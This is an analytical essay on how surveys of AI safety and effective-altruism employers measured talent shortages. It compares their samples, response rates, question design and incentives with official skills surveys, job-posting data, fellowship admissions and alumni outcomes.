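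Organisers tend to know people who share their outlook, so a survey of their contacts will probably lean towards their opinions. In 2023, for example, 14 AI safety experts said that, on the whole, engaging with effective altruism improved people's AI safety work, but Justen and colleagues warned that CEA was less likely to know experts who thought the opposite. Answers about hiring could be skewed in the same way. A university laboratory or security firm with no ties to effective altruism may care less about an applicant's commitment to the cause, and it was less likely to receive a questionnaire.

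The purpose of a meeting also affects who attends. Because the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum focused on branding and funding, some guests worked in communications or fundraising. The median guest rated outreach to very rich people 7.5 times as valuable as outreach to undergraduates at top universities. Rethink Priorities thought the event's focus might have influenced these answers. The focus may also have raised the score for media skills.

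80,000 Hours disclosed that three respondents to each of its 2017 and 2018 surveys were its own staff. MATS chose organisations for its 2025 interviews based on its own understanding of the field, so it could not include employers it didn't know about.

80,000 Hours tested how much its choice of respondents mattered. In 2018 it recounted the answers about where to donate, giving each organisation one vote, and its conclusions barely changed. When it added answers from animal-welfare and anti-poverty staff, the median value of a donation to animal welfare rose from 10% to 23% of the value of a donation to movement building, but the same causes still ranked highest. Someone could run a similar check on hiring by surveying a random sample of all the organisations that had advertised an AI safety job in the past year and comparing their answers with those of the usual invitees.

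### Why the falling response rates are not a trend

| Year | Asked | Answered | Rate | How surveyors reached them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44 | 38 | 86% | Mostly at the Leaders Forum |
| 2018 | 55 | 37 | 67% | Mostly at the Leaders Forum, some by email |
| 2019 | 56 | 33 | 59% | Questionnaire sent to forum invitees, mostly answered beforehand |
| 2023 | 54 | 19 | 35% | Questionnaire sent to AI safety experts |
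| 2024, shorter version | About 100 organisations | 7 | About 7% | Email, much of it probably lost in junk folders |

The surveys in the table asked different people in different settings, so the falling response rates don't necessarily show that employers are growing tired of surveys. A guest at a small conference is easier to persuade to answer than a researcher who gets an email from a group they may not work with. The 2024 forum is missing from the table because Rethink Priorities reported how many people answered, 25, but not how many were asked.

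In 2017, 80,000 Hours sometimes replaced a person who declined with the next most senior person in the same organisation. The response rate would have been high without these replacements. Even if all six people who declined were replaced, 32 of the 38 first choices answered, or 84%. But only about 60% of those attending the same forum filled in a second questionnaire, on what was holding the movement back. That is 26 percentage points below the first survey's overall response rate, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on how the organisers ask.

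A low response rate still leaves more room for error. Suppose 12 of the 19 respondents in 2023 (63%) had wanted more security experts. The true figure for everyone asked would be 22% (12 out of 54) if none of the 35 non-respondents agreed, and 87% if all of them did. At the 2017 response rate, the same 63% would put the true figure between 55% and 68%. The extremes are unlikely, but readers of the 2023 survey have to assume much more about the non-respondents.

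### What one or two answers can change

With 19 respondents, each person accounts for just over five percentage points. If ten of them favour something, support is 53%, a majority. If two of those ten had answered differently, it would be 42%. With 25 respondents, two changed answers move a percentage by eight points. They can also move an average on a 1-to-7 scale by almost half a point, if both people switch from one end to the other.

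One or two respondents could have changed the small differences in these surveys, but not the large ones. In 2024, two people answering differently could not have closed the gap between leadership, at 6.8, and philosophical training, at 3.0. But in 2018, when leaders picked the skills their own organisations needed, operations and management had 20 votes each and generalist research had 19, so one person could have changed the order. The next skill, machine learning, had only 11 votes, so it is fairly safe to say that the first three were the most popular, but not which of them came first.

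Many questions also had fewer answers than the survey had respondents. In 2018, 37 people took part, but the average question had 25 answers. Averages for the questions about money were the easiest to distort because answers had no upper limit. In 2017, a single answer more than doubled the average value given for a senior hire.

Small numbers would matter less if the surveys covered nearly everyone. A survey of 38 people from a field with 40 employers would have little sampling error. In 2017, 80,000 Hours largely succeeded in reaching every organisation that met its criteria. That would be much harder now because AI safety teams are spread across companies, universities and governments.

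### Employers that closed or never opened

Even a complete list of employers would leave out those that had closed, which can make a shortage look milder than it was. Suppose ten organisations rate their shortage of money from 0 to 4. Two answer 4 and the other eight answer 1, so the average is 1.6. By the next survey, the two have run out of money and closed. The average falls to 1.0, so the field appears better funded even though no organisation has received more money.

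Some of the 2017 respondents ran young projects that were short of money, and some of these could have closed before the next survey and dropped out of its figures. A project that failed for lack of a director would also be missing from the figures on talent. Surveyors have not reported going back to closed organisations to ask what went wrong, though interviewing a few founders would take little effort.

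The surveys also leave out organisations that nobody has founded yet, which is the basis of the objection about asking companies how many chief executives they want. Surveys therefore probably understate the need for founders and for people whose ideas don't fit any current team. Funders can fill part of the gap by describing projects they would support but nobody has proposed. Rejected grant applicants could also say whom they would have hired.

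### What the questions did to the answers

80,000 Hours listed 19 skills in its 2017 survey and 23 in its 2018 survey, but neither list included information security, so respondents couldn't choose it. In 2023, CEA asked AI safety experts about a list of groups that did include security experts, and security experts came first. Theft of AI models had probably become a bigger worry by then, and the respondents were different, but the earlier surveys still can't show that leaders had no interest in security. Surveys would catch needs like this if they asked people to describe their last unfilled post in their own words before showing them any list.

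Questions about the whole field have a different weakness, since leaders are partly guessing and may be repeating what other leaders have told them. If 23 people have all heard the same argument for hiring policy experts, their 23 votes may be little better evidence than one. The surveys therefore probably overstate needs that people often talk about. Surveyors could ask respondents to name an employer they know has failed to fill such a post, and count only the votes of those who can.

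Hurried respondents make errors in both directions. 80,000 Hours found that many respondents in 2017 had answered one of the harder questions with 1/*x* instead of *x*. Someone who meant ten would have written a tenth, an error of a factor of 100. Those mistakes were big enough to notice, but smaller ones would have looked like ordinary differences of opinion. 80,000 Hours had tested its questions beforehand but still admitted that some were vague.

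By 2018, respondents could also have read the previous year's results. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that this might have influenced what they said a hire was worth, and noted that the earlier figures had been widely discussed and largely accepted. Someone who has read that a junior hire is worth $250,000 is unlikely to start from $20,000. This pulls answers towards those of the last survey, so a real change looks smaller than it is and agreement between years looks more impressive than it is. At a minimum, surveyors could ask respondents whether they remember the old results and report the two groups separately.

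Changes in wording made answers hard to compare over time, as with the question about the value of a hire in 2024. Keeping the wording the same helps only if the respondents are similar too. In 2023 and 2024, people at the Meta Coordination Forum answered the same questions about AI safety and effective altruism. Agreement that effective altruism should promote AI safety more than its other ideas fell by more than a point on a seven-point scale, the only statistically significant change. Rethink Priorities could not tell whether decision makers had changed their minds or the organisers had invited different ones. Comparing answers from the same ten people in both years would have settled much of this. When surveyors change a question, they could give half the respondents the old wording and half the new, though with 25 people the result would be very rough.

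### Who gains from a reported shortage

Employers who answer a survey have a reason to exaggerate their need for talent, or at least no reason to be careful, because reporting a need has no downside for them and may bring them more applicants. The surveys could also serve as recruitment material. When 80,000 Hours published its results in 2017 and 2018, it invited readers to get in touch about working for the organisations in the survey.

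Employers also have some incentives to understate their need for talent. A director may not want to tell funders that an important post has been empty for a year. An employer that received 670 applications for its last opening may not want to encourage more. Surveys could reduce distortion in both directions by asking employers for facts, such as how long each post has been open, what it pays and how many people they interviewed.

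Training programs have a more complicated interest. MATS asks employers what they need, trains people for them, and has to persuade others that the training is worthwhile. MATS's *Program Manager* gives one person the duties of asking hiring managers and grantmakers about talent needs, and of analysing the program's impact and reporting the results to external stakeholders, who presumably include funders. A finding that the field is short of the people MATS trains would help with both tasks. Employers who have hired MATS graduates may also be the easiest to interview and the most likely to approve of fellowships.

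This is a reason for caution, but nobody appears to have shown that it distorted MATS's findings. MATS also reported some findings that were awkward for it, including its doubts about whether managers needed special training and the complaint that three-month fellowships were too short a trial.

MATS also loses if it gets the answer wrong, because its graduates will not find jobs and employers will stop trusting its recommendations. An outsider with no such interests might get as few answers as the 2024 survey did by email. The researchers who had better access were usually frank about the limits of their surveys. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund recommended a grant for the 2024 survey before it began, and warned then that readers might defer to the results without checking whether they applied to their own situation. Rethink Priorities repeated the warning at the top of its report.

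Anonymity makes all of this harder to check. Most respondents in 2017 and 2018 wanted 80,000 Hours to anonymise their answers before sharing them, so it published counts, averages and percentiles but not individual replies. Those figures at least showed how widely opinions varied, which the consensus that yams and colleagues published in 2024 did not. An interviewer who already has a theory will also more easily remember the answers that fit it.

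Employers have good reasons to want anonymity, since in a small field a job title and a team size can be enough to identify someone. But MATS could have published the number of interviews behind each claim without naming anybody. It could also have let a second person read the notes in confidence and write a separate summary.

### How an official survey counts shortages

The UK government has surveyed employers about skills since 2011, using methods that a larger budget allows. The *Employer Skills Survey 2024 UK report* covers interviews at 22,712 workplaces between June 2024 and January 2025. The researchers drew workplaces at random from a commercial database, with additions from the government's business register, and weighted the answers to match the size and industry of all British workplaces with at least two people on the payroll. The report generally gives no figure based on fewer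 than 50 workplaces, whereas the largest of the main surveys of AI safety and effective-altruism employers had 38 respondents in total.

The survey team asks employers how many current vacancies they have, which are hard to fill and why, rather than only whether they are short of talent. A vacancy counts as a skill-shortage vacancy if it is hard to fill because applicants lack the necessary skills, qualifications or experience. In 2024 employers found 37% of their vacancies hard to fill, but only 27% of all vacancies were skill-shortage vacancies. So more than a quarter of the hard-to-fill vacancies had some other cause.

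Many of the shortages that AI safety employers describe would not meet this definition. A post may be hard to fill even when applicants are skilled, because the director has no time to try them out or because few of them care enough about the mission. These problems can be serious, but they call for more supervision or a different way of finding applicants, and not necessarily for another machine learning course.

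The official survey is also much better tested. *Employer Skills Survey 2022-2024* (2025), which explains the method, describes 20 interviews to check how employers understood new questions, followed by 100 trial interviews. One new question asked whether a workplace's main business involved protecting or restoring the environment. The team added examples and a follow-up question to prevent misunderstandings. Some employers still appeared to say yes when this was not their main business, so the team left the answers out of the published data. AI safety surveyors have published answers about the value of a hire, with warnings, even when they thought respondents had misunderstood the questions.

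The official survey's published response rate is 65%, but that counts only workplaces where interviewers got a final answer. The 22,712 interviews were 21% of all the workplaces on the list, a lower rate than CEA achieved in 2023. The official survey's advantage is that its team knew who was on the list, so they could adjust for the kinds of workplace that seldom took part. Interviewers also called even the smallest workplaces at least eight times before giving up. Some gaps remained because no bank would provide contact details for its branches.

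The official survey also changed its methods, switching from quota sampling to random sampling between its 2017 and 2022 rounds. Skill-shortage vacancies rose from 22% to 36% of all vacancies between those rounds. The pandemic and Brexit may explain most of the rise, but the change of method makes the comparison less certain.

AI safety has too few employers for a survey of this size, and doesn't need one this large. Its surveys could use the same sequence of questions with almost no extra effort.

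### Do reported shortages survive closer measurement?

The official survey still relies on employers to say why a post is hard to fill, and they may be mistaken. An employer that pays badly or takes months to reply to applicants may blame the applicants. *Developing a New European Indicator of Potential Skill Shortages* (McGuinness, Staffa and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 studies that relied on employers' reports and found that no two measured shortages the same way. It also cited a European analysis in which 47% of employers reported difficulty recruiting graduates with the right skills, but only 12% of graduate employers appeared to face a genuine skill shortage.

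A similar gap appeared in American manufacturing. In 2011 an industry association and the consultancy Deloitte reported that 74% of manufacturers said a lack of skilled production workers had seriously harmed their ability to expand or become more productive. The Economic Policy Institute's *Why Claims of Skills Shortages in Manufacturing Are Overblown* describes a survey of a random sample of factories, conducted in 2012 and 2013 by Paul Osterman and Andrew Weaver of MIT. About 24% of the factories had a production job open for three months or more, and 16% said that lack of access to skilled workers was a major obstacle to financial success. Wages had not risen as one would expect in a shortage.

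Osterman and Weaver pointed out that every employer, even one with no trouble hiring, gains when the public pays to train more workers. That could explain some of the difference between 74% and 16%, but the two surveys also used different questions and took place at different times. Osterman and Weaver's own survey had a response rate of 35.7%, almost the same as CEA's in 2023, but they had 903 replies and knew the size, region and industry of the factories that did not reply. They found that factories with more than 100 employees were less likely to answer, so they gave more weight to the large factories that did. CEA could have done a simpler check by comparing the employers and job titles of the 19 experts who replied with those of the 35 who did not.

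The results for factories may not carry over to AI safety, where employers want much rarer skills. *Skill demands and mismatch in U.S. Manufacturing*, a later article on the same survey, found that even in manufacturing, demand for more advanced reading and mathematics predicted long-term vacancies, though high-tech factories had no more trouble hiring than others. McGuinness and colleagues used job characteristics such as complexity and pay to estimate that shortages were likely for about 2% of vacancies across the European Union, but for 5.1% of those for computing professionals. They counted only demanding jobs, so their figures are not comparable with the British 27%, but the gap between them does suggest that technical fields are more prone to shortages than most.

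*Hiring Difficulties and Firm Growth* (Le Barbanchon, Ronchi and Sauvagnat, 2025) found that hiring difficulties reduced firms' employment, sales and profits, with larger effects where the work was highly skilled and non-routine. This result does not depend on employers' opinions. An earlier draft, *Hiring Difficulties and Firms' Growth* (2022), measured how long French vacancies in each occupation took to fill and compared firms that relied on those occupations to different degrees. Firms responded by raising wages, keeping more of their existing staff and lowering their hiring standards. Some AI safety employers have instead kept their standards and left posts empty when they could not find the right person.

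Many hiring difficulties may be specific to particular employers. *How can we explain recruitment difficulties anticipated by companies*, a French government study, found that firms of similar size in the same place and industry expected different difficulties, and that most of the variation remained unexplained. The study suggested management, human resources and a firm's reputation as possible causes. In AI safety, a surveyor could find two organisations that offer similar pay for similar jobs, one of which fills its posts in a month and the other in a year, and ask both how they recruit. This might reveal more than asking 30 directors what the field lacks.

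## Do job postings and hiring outcomes match what employers say?

If AI safety employers can't find the people they say they need, their vacancies should stay open for a long time or keep reappearing on job boards. Few applicants should be able to do the work, however many apply, and pay should rise. If the shortage starts before people apply for jobs, training programs should also have places they can't fill.

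Hardly anyone has measured vacancies or hiring outcomes in AI safety. There appears to be no public record of how long jobs stay open or how pay for the same job has changed. Some employers have published how many people applied for a job, but seldom how many were good enough. An evaluation specialist who studied AI safety training programs in 2026 had seen no public test of whether the field was short of people or short of the capacity to absorb them. The specialist suggested measuring how long vacancies last, how often employers re-advertise and how many people apply per hire, and asked employers to share their data.

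In the comments on Siobhan Ball's *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* (2025), someone who publishes animal advocacy jobs reported on about 3,000 postings from 2021 to 2024. Employers had re-posted 18% of some 380 high-impact jobs, but only 2.5% of the rest. The high-impact group was partly defined by skills already thought to be scarce, so comparing the two rates is a way to check that belief against what employers did. Employers sometimes re-post a job to hire a second person, and growing organisations may do this more often, but that seems unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference. 80,000 Hours could make the same calculation for AI safety from its job board.

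### Three years of job postings

Weronika Zurek, who reviewed the evidence on hiring in spring 2026, also analysed 3,654 AI safety and security postings from the 80,000 Hours job board. They came from 540 organisations and appeared between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026. 80,000 Hours tags each posting with the one to three skills it considers most important, and Zurek counted the tags.

| Skill | Postings | Share of all postings |
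|---|---|---|
| Research | 1,571 | 43% |
| Policy | 890 | 24.4% |
| Software engineering | 758 | 20.7% |
| Operations | 702 | 19.2% |
| Information security | 683 | 18.7% |
| Management | 512 | 14% |
| Outreach | 253 | 6.9% |

The figure for operations is too high because that tag also covered strategy until mid-2024. Zurek roughly estimates the true operations share at 15.2%. Strategy appeared on 12.2% of postings after 1 June 2024.

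"Research" covers more than technical work. It appeared with policy on 414 postings and with software engineering on only 362. Using the 43% to measure demand for machine-learning researchers would therefore overestimate that demand.

Different employers wanted quite different people:

| Employer | Postings | Most common tags |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | Information security 48.7%, software engineering 39.2%, research 37.1% |
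| Nonprofits | 440 | Research 46.6%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Public institutions | 386 | Policy 54.9%, research 48.2%, software engineering 23.6% |
| Universities | 229 | Research 85.6%, policy 22.3%, information security 19.7% |

These groups cover only 1,700 postings. Zurek left out more than half of the postings, many of them from small companies, because she could not reliably classify hundreds of unfamiliar organisations.

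The UK's AI Security Institute posted 215 of the 386 public-sector jobs and wanted software engineers for 33% of them. Other public institutions wanted them for only 11.7% of their jobs, so the combined figure of 23.6% isn't typical of either. Anthropic posted 253 of the AI companies' jobs, but its needs were close to those of the other companies, so it had little effect on their combined figures.

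In 2023, AI safety experts put information security specialists at the top of the list of people the field should try to attract. The job postings are consistent with that view, since AI companies posted 18% of all the jobs but 46% of those with a security tag.

Zurek also looked at 349 leadership roles, which she identified by words such as "Director", "Head" and "Chief" in the title. Of these, 52.4% were tagged management, 35.5% operations, 33.8% policy and only 8.6% research. She concluded that turning researchers into leaders was probably not the right approach.

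The tags can't support such a strong conclusion. Nearly half of the leadership roles had no management tag, though most directors and heads presumably manage people. If the tags omit management that often, they could easily omit a need for research experience too. They do show that employers looking for a leader seldom made research one of the main requirements.

The job board is also not independent of the surveys. 80,000 Hours ran several of the surveys and decides which jobs are promising enough to list, so agreement between the two partly reflects one organisation's judgement. In *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (March 2025), 80,000 Hours noted that demand for policy skills had risen after mid-2023, around the time it moved AI governance to the top of its career rankings. The rise may have come from employers wanting more policy staff or from 80,000 Hours looking harder for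 policy jobs.

Some survey answers can't be checked against the postings. In the 2025 survey by 80,000 Hours, employers said Mandarin speakers and Europeans who know about AI were among the hardest people to hire, but the job board has no skill tag for either group.

### The most advertised skill may not be the scarcest

Postings measure demand, but a shortage also depends on supply. Suppose employers advertise 400 research jobs and 40 security jobs in a year, making research by far the most advertised skill. If 4,000 people could do the research jobs and only 20 could do the security jobs, there are ten candidates for every research job, while half of the security jobs will stay empty.

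The board listed about 520 research jobs a year, while Zurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026, or roughly four or five fellows for each advertised job. The true ratio of job seekers to openings is probably lower. Many fellows will return to a degree or an existing job, and some will do a second fellowship. One posting can also lead to several hires, the board misses some jobs, and the number of postings has been growing. But even if the true ratio is half as high, a general shortage of junior researchers seems unlikely. The field could still lack people with a particular specialism or people who can supervise junior researchers.

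Job postings can also understate how scarce a skill is, because many organisations fill roles through people they know. An employer that wants an experienced research director may approach three candidates privately and never advertise the role. If all three decline, the role stays empty but doesn't appear in any count of postings.

### Are the jobs junior or senior?

80,000 Hours listed an average of 63 AI-related jobs a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, though part of the increase may be because it got better at finding them. Most were for junior people, with one to four years of experience, or mid-career people, with five to nine. Jobs for these groups also increased the most. Fewer jobs were for complete beginners or people with ten years or more.

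AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) seems to show the opposite. On 17 June 2026, eight AI safety organisations had 69 open roles between them. Of these, 46% had senior titles, such as "Director", "Principal" or "Chief of Staff", and only 6% (about four jobs) were open to beginners. A job counted as open to beginners if its title included a word like "intern" or "junior", or if its description asked for no more than two years of experience.

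Much of the disagreement comes from these definitions. 80,000 Hours counts a job that requires three years of experience as junior, while the snapshot counts it as closed to beginners. Only 11 of the 69 roles stated a minimum, and the median of those minimums was four years, which 80,000 Hours would still call junior. Titles can also be misleading, since a chief of staff at a nonprofit with six employees may have only five years of work experience.

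AIS Hiring Snapshot also covers far fewer employers, because it includes only organisations whose hiring systems have a public feed. It did find the same pattern across the eight organisations and a similarly small share of early-career jobs at Anthropic, though most of Anthropic's jobs are not in safety.

A count of the jobs open on one day also exaggerates the share of jobs that are slow to fill. Suppose employers advertise 10 junior posts and 5 senior posts every month, and junior posts take one month to fill while senior posts take three. A third of the posts advertised are senior, but on any given day 10 junior and 15 senior posts are open, so 60% of the open posts are senior. If this explains part of the gap, the snapshot is indirect evidence that senior people are harder to find.

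Employers may also have changed what they want. Fifteen months passed between the two reports, and in late 2025 employers told MATS that AI agents would reduce their need for junior staff. 80,000 Hours could check this by applying its experience categories to its 2026 postings.

Both reports probably understate senior hiring. 80,000 Hours often heard from employers who would love to hire people with many years or even decades of experience, but it thought these jobs might rarely be advertised. If so, its finding that most advertised jobs were junior or mid-career is weak evidence of which people were scarce.

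### What happened when employers tried to hire

Application counts are the easiest figures to find and the least informative. Ball applied for about 25 jobs linked to effective altruism in the first half of 2025, each of which attracted hundreds of candidates. One, at Open Philanthropy, drew more than 1,200. A commenter guessed that at least 800 of those applications were nonsense or had taken almost no effort. A staff member at 80,000 Hours replied that five hiring rounds there had each drawn between 91 and 137 applicants.

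The share of applicants hired is not a much better measure, because a low share could mean either that an employer had plenty of excellent applicants or that nearly all of them were unsuitable. The Centre for Effective Altruism hired about 2% of its applicants, compared with about 4% among customers of Ashby, a recruitment software company.

*Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (Draganov and Robertson, 2026) describes a hiring round at Arcadia Impact, a London nonprofit, where Andrew Draganov had to hire seven researchers at once for a new team. Arcadia paid 50 applicants about $200 each to spend four hours writing a research proposal, and graded the proposals anonymously. Draganov thought this test and the applicants' references would have been enough to judge their research ability, and that the interviews mainly helped show whether someone would fit in.

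The team filled its posts, and Draganov thought hiring had gone "very well". So at least one new organisation found seven researchers within a few months, for about $10,000 in test fees plus staff time. But the job may have been unusually attractive because it involved working closely with the AI Security Institute. Draganov was also judging people who had only just started.

Coefficient Giving had a much harder time hiring grantmakers. In late 2025, Mendel wrote in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that when he received his offer a year earlier, the funder had no other candidates left. His team now wanted three or four more people and was not sure it could find them. It was looking for people who could succeed as researchers, but most of them wanted to stay in research.

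The team's spending is also consistent with a shortage of people. It tripled its staff in a year, to three grant investigators, and its grants rose from $40 million to an expected $140 million or more. Mendel thought grant quality had stayed about the same. A larger budget or a better supply of projects could explain some of the growth, but the funder evidently found good uses for the extra staff.

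Employers who are short of people can also lower their standards. Mendel expected his team to lower its standards slightly. The team feared the long-term effects of going further, though he admitted this might be the wrong choice. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving was trying to hire at least ten grantmakers and senior generalists across five teams, and called itself "acutely capacity-constrained". All of this comes from an employer trying to attract candidates, but a post with only one remaining candidate is stronger evidence of a shortage than a high score on a questionnaire.

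Some positions stay empty even when good people apply. Experienced professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* noticed that organisations received hundreds of applications and still left positions unfilled for months. This may be partly because applications take so long to read. One organisation received 670, which would take 56 hours to read at five minutes each. Spending 30 seconds on each, the shortest time anyone mentioned, would cut that to less than six hours, but the reader could easily miss a good candidate with an unfamiliar background.

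One interviewee said that some large technology companies avoid long searches by making an offer to the first candidate who meets every requirement. If an AI safety employer hired this way and still could not fill a post, that would be much stronger evidence of a shortage.

| What employers say | What postings show | What hiring shows | How well the evidence supports a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
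| The field needs information security experts | A security tag on 18.7% of all postings and 48.7% of those from AI companies | No published figures on how long these posts stay open | Strong evidence of demand; a shortage is plausible but untested |
| The field needs leaders | 349 leadership roles in three years, most often with a management tag | A few accounts of long searches | Weak |
| The field needs researchers | Research is the most common tag, at 43% | Arcadia Impact filled seven posts at once, and thousands of people finish fellowships | Weak for juniors, stronger for people who can supervise them |
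| The field needs senior staff | Few senior postings in 2025, but 46% senior titles in the 2026 snapshot | Coefficient Giving struggled to find grantmakers | Fairly strong for grantmakers, mostly indirect for other roles |

### Training places and the people who want them

Fellowships are hard to get into. Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, titled after the program's own rate, says that rates below 5% are very common. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many programs accept fewer than 3%. MATS accepted 33% of its applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025.

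These rates make the competition look somewhat worse than it is. The 4.3% rate for MATS includes everyone who began an application, but about 7% of those who completed every stage were accepted. People also apply to several programs. If the same 1,000 people apply to five programs with 50 places each, each program accepts 5% of them, but 25% get a place somewhere. Applying to several programs is easier than it sounds because the questions are similar. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), an applicant reports spending 22 hours on the MATS application, including its tests, and recommends reusing the answers elsewhere.

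MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows where people dropped out in the summer 2026 round:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Went forward to mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS used scores produced by an AI model to cut the pool to a size its mentors could review, so the 1,187 people who passed the first screen but did not reach the mentors may have been suitable. The mentors then ranked 189 people, and the 63 who received no offer went on a waiting list, one for every two people MATS accepted.

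Other programs left places empty. Someone at ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, said a program with room for 25 people might run with 15 because only 15 of 100 applicants met its standard. Zurek found 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships, and at least a few had accepted fewer people than they had room for, perhaps because too few applicants met the basic requirements.

Those empty places are the closest thing to direct evidence of a shortage of trainees, but MATS's waiting list suggests that some people who could have filled them had applied to a different program. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* proposes that each program invite applicants whom the others narrowly rejected straight to its second round. If places still stayed empty, a real shortage would be more likely.

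People in the field disagree about who counts as a suitable candidate. MATS reported that the technical ability of its fellows had risen steadily. The head of another AI safety organisation thought their typical quality had fallen, and complained that half of them could not explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. MATS disputed this, but agreed that many of its mentors cared more about skill in running experiments than about strategy. An employer who wants both experimental skill and a grasp of strategy will find far fewer good candidates than one who wants only experimental skill.

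### Where the fellows go

MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety and 10% founded an AI safety organisation. Chris Clay examined 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and also arrived at about 80%. Clay had no formal definition of working in AI safety and judged each case by eye, with help from AI tools. People who have left the field may also be less likely to mention an old fellowship on LinkedIn.

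At least 72 of the 647 (11%) had done another fellowship afterwards. Among alumni of ERA, a research fellowship, the figure was 20%. These people were still in the field, but an employer had not necessarily hired them.

Many people who work on AI safety don't have a job in it. In a 2024 survey by MATS, 78% of the 72 alumni who replied were doing alignment work, 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers. The response rate was 46%, so the share of all alumni doing alignment work could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply were doing it, to 90%, if all of them were.

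MATS also followed up with participants who stayed on for an extra research phase after the main program in spring 2024. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety. But 33% were independent researchers, only 6% worked at technical safety organisations, and 17% had not found employment. If employers had been desperate for junior researchers in late 2024, more of this carefully selected group should have had jobs.

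Later groups may have done better. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. At least 83% of respondents from each recent cohort reported working at an AI safety organisation. For the newest cohort, MATS lists 94% as working at AI safety organisations and 100% as working at leading AI companies, so the categories must overlap almost completely or contain errors. MATS also warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply, and treats the results as an upper bound.

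The outcome at Anthropic is more convincing. More than 40% of the first cohort of its fellowship for safety researchers later joined the company full-time, after it had watched them work for months. But Anthropic had also selected these fellows, and might have hired some of them without a fellowship.

Placement figures may also overstate a program's effect, because some participants would have entered the field anyway. Suppose 80 of 100 fellows later work in AI safety, but so do 65 of 100 equally able people who narrowly missed a place. The program then added 15 people to the field. If employers would have filled ten of those 15 jobs with someone just as good, the field gained only five people. In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that determined may well have found another route into AI safety.

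The evaluation specialist found that none of 17 training programs had published a comparison with rejected applicants. Programs already have the scores needed to compare people just above the cut-off with those just below it. MATS, for example, could follow its 126 offers and 63 waiting-list candidates for 18 months. Single programs are small, so several would probably need to combine their data.

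Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that the program mainly tries to get strong people into AI safety sooner, and that assigning places at random would waste volunteer mentors' time. Comparing past applicants would avoid wasting mentors' time and could also measure how much sooner fellows found work. Others pointed out that this comparison would reveal little about the best fellows, who may account for most of a program's value, because they are far above the cut-off.

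To learn whether a fellow had displaced someone else, the specialist suggested asking employers when they hired the fellow what they would have done if the fellow had not applied, and who the other finalists were. Employers would have a good case that suitable people are scarce if they would otherwise have left the job empty, but not if they had an equally good second choice.

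## What the surveys changed in career advice, training and grants

80,000 Hours and MATS have said that employers' survey answers changed what they did. An organisation's own account is good evidence of influence, though people sometimes cite a survey to justify what they already wanted to do. Without such an account, influence is still plausible if a change matched a survey's findings and came soon after it.

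### Whom 80,000 Hours wrote for

In its 2018 survey report, 80,000 Hours said it had spent the past year shifting its material away from newcomers and towards people close to working full-time on important problems, because it agreed with the leaders about where the bottleneck was. This account credits the leaders with influence, but 80,000 Hours had also reached its own opinion, which they may only have confirmed.

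80,000 Hours' *Annual Review* (2019) describes a year spent on long podcast interviews and on replacing a career guide that staff thought too basic for their most promising readers. The podcast grew from 4,000 subscribers to 15,000. According to an appendix to the review (80,000 Hours, 2019), the organisation also removed most links to its career quiz, one of the largest sources of newsletter subscribers. Visits to the website stayed at 1.6 million, but people spent 60% more time on its articles and podcasts.

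The career changes 80,000 Hours recorded also fit the new focus. The number of changes in its lowest category fell from 632 in 2017 to 487 in 2018, while the number in its second-highest category rose from two to ten. However, people took an average of 1.2 years after receiving advice to reach that category, so several of the ten had probably started before the new material appeared. 80,000 Hours also continued to bring in newcomers, as a quarter of the people who got involved in effective altruism in 2018 had first heard of it there, up from 9% in 2016.

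A different sample might have led 80,000 Hours in another direction. When it asked nine people at animal-welfare and anti-poverty organisations the same question, they said the bottleneck came earlier, in getting people interested and helping them take their first steps.

The 2017 survey also affected how urgently 80,000 Hours thought people should start useful work. According to the appendix, 80,000 Hours began 2018, because of the survey, with very high discount rates, which favour working immediately over years of preparation. It then found reasons for low rates and ended the year giving some weight to both. It decided to rely less on the survey's values for recent hires when justifying its advice.

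### The operations campaign

Operations tied for fifth place in the 2017 survey, with 23 mentions. But when 80,000 Hours published the results, it highlighted "significant demand" for operations, administrative and executive-assistant staff. It thought people undervalued this work because it was unglamorous, and promised to write more about it.

80,000 Hours based its article *Operations management* largely on the survey and on advice from 12 people who had worked in operations roles. The article ranked roles by how many leaders wanted them for their own organisations, leaving out answers that did not name a role, such as good judgement. Operations came third, behind generalist research and management.

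The 12 advisers provided little independent check, since all of them had worked at organisations in the survey. The survey's dollar values did not distinguish between skills, so 80,000 Hours asked two managers how much operations staff were worth. One, Kyle Scott, valued a good junior hire at $300,000 and a senior one at $5 million. The other expected an excellent hire to be worth as much as the higher answers in the survey.

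80,000 Hours lists the article as first appearing in March 2018. *Tanya Singh on ending the operations management bottleneck in effective altruism* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) returned to the subject that July.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2017 | Leaders mention operations 23 times |
| November 2017 | 80,000 Hours publishes the results and promises more on operations |
| March 2018 | It publishes the operations article |
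| June 2018 | Most leaders answer the next survey, with 41 mentions of operations |
| 22 June 2018 | It releases a podcast interview with Tara Mac Aulay on operations |
| 11 July 2018 | It releases the interview with Tanya Singh |
| October 2018 | It publishes the new results |

The 2017 survey informed the campaign, as 80,000 Hours said. The article may have influenced the 2018 answers, since leaders had three months to read it. The podcasts probably had little effect, because many leaders would have answered before hearing them. 80,000 Hours used the Mac Aulay episode to discuss what it had got wrong in the article.

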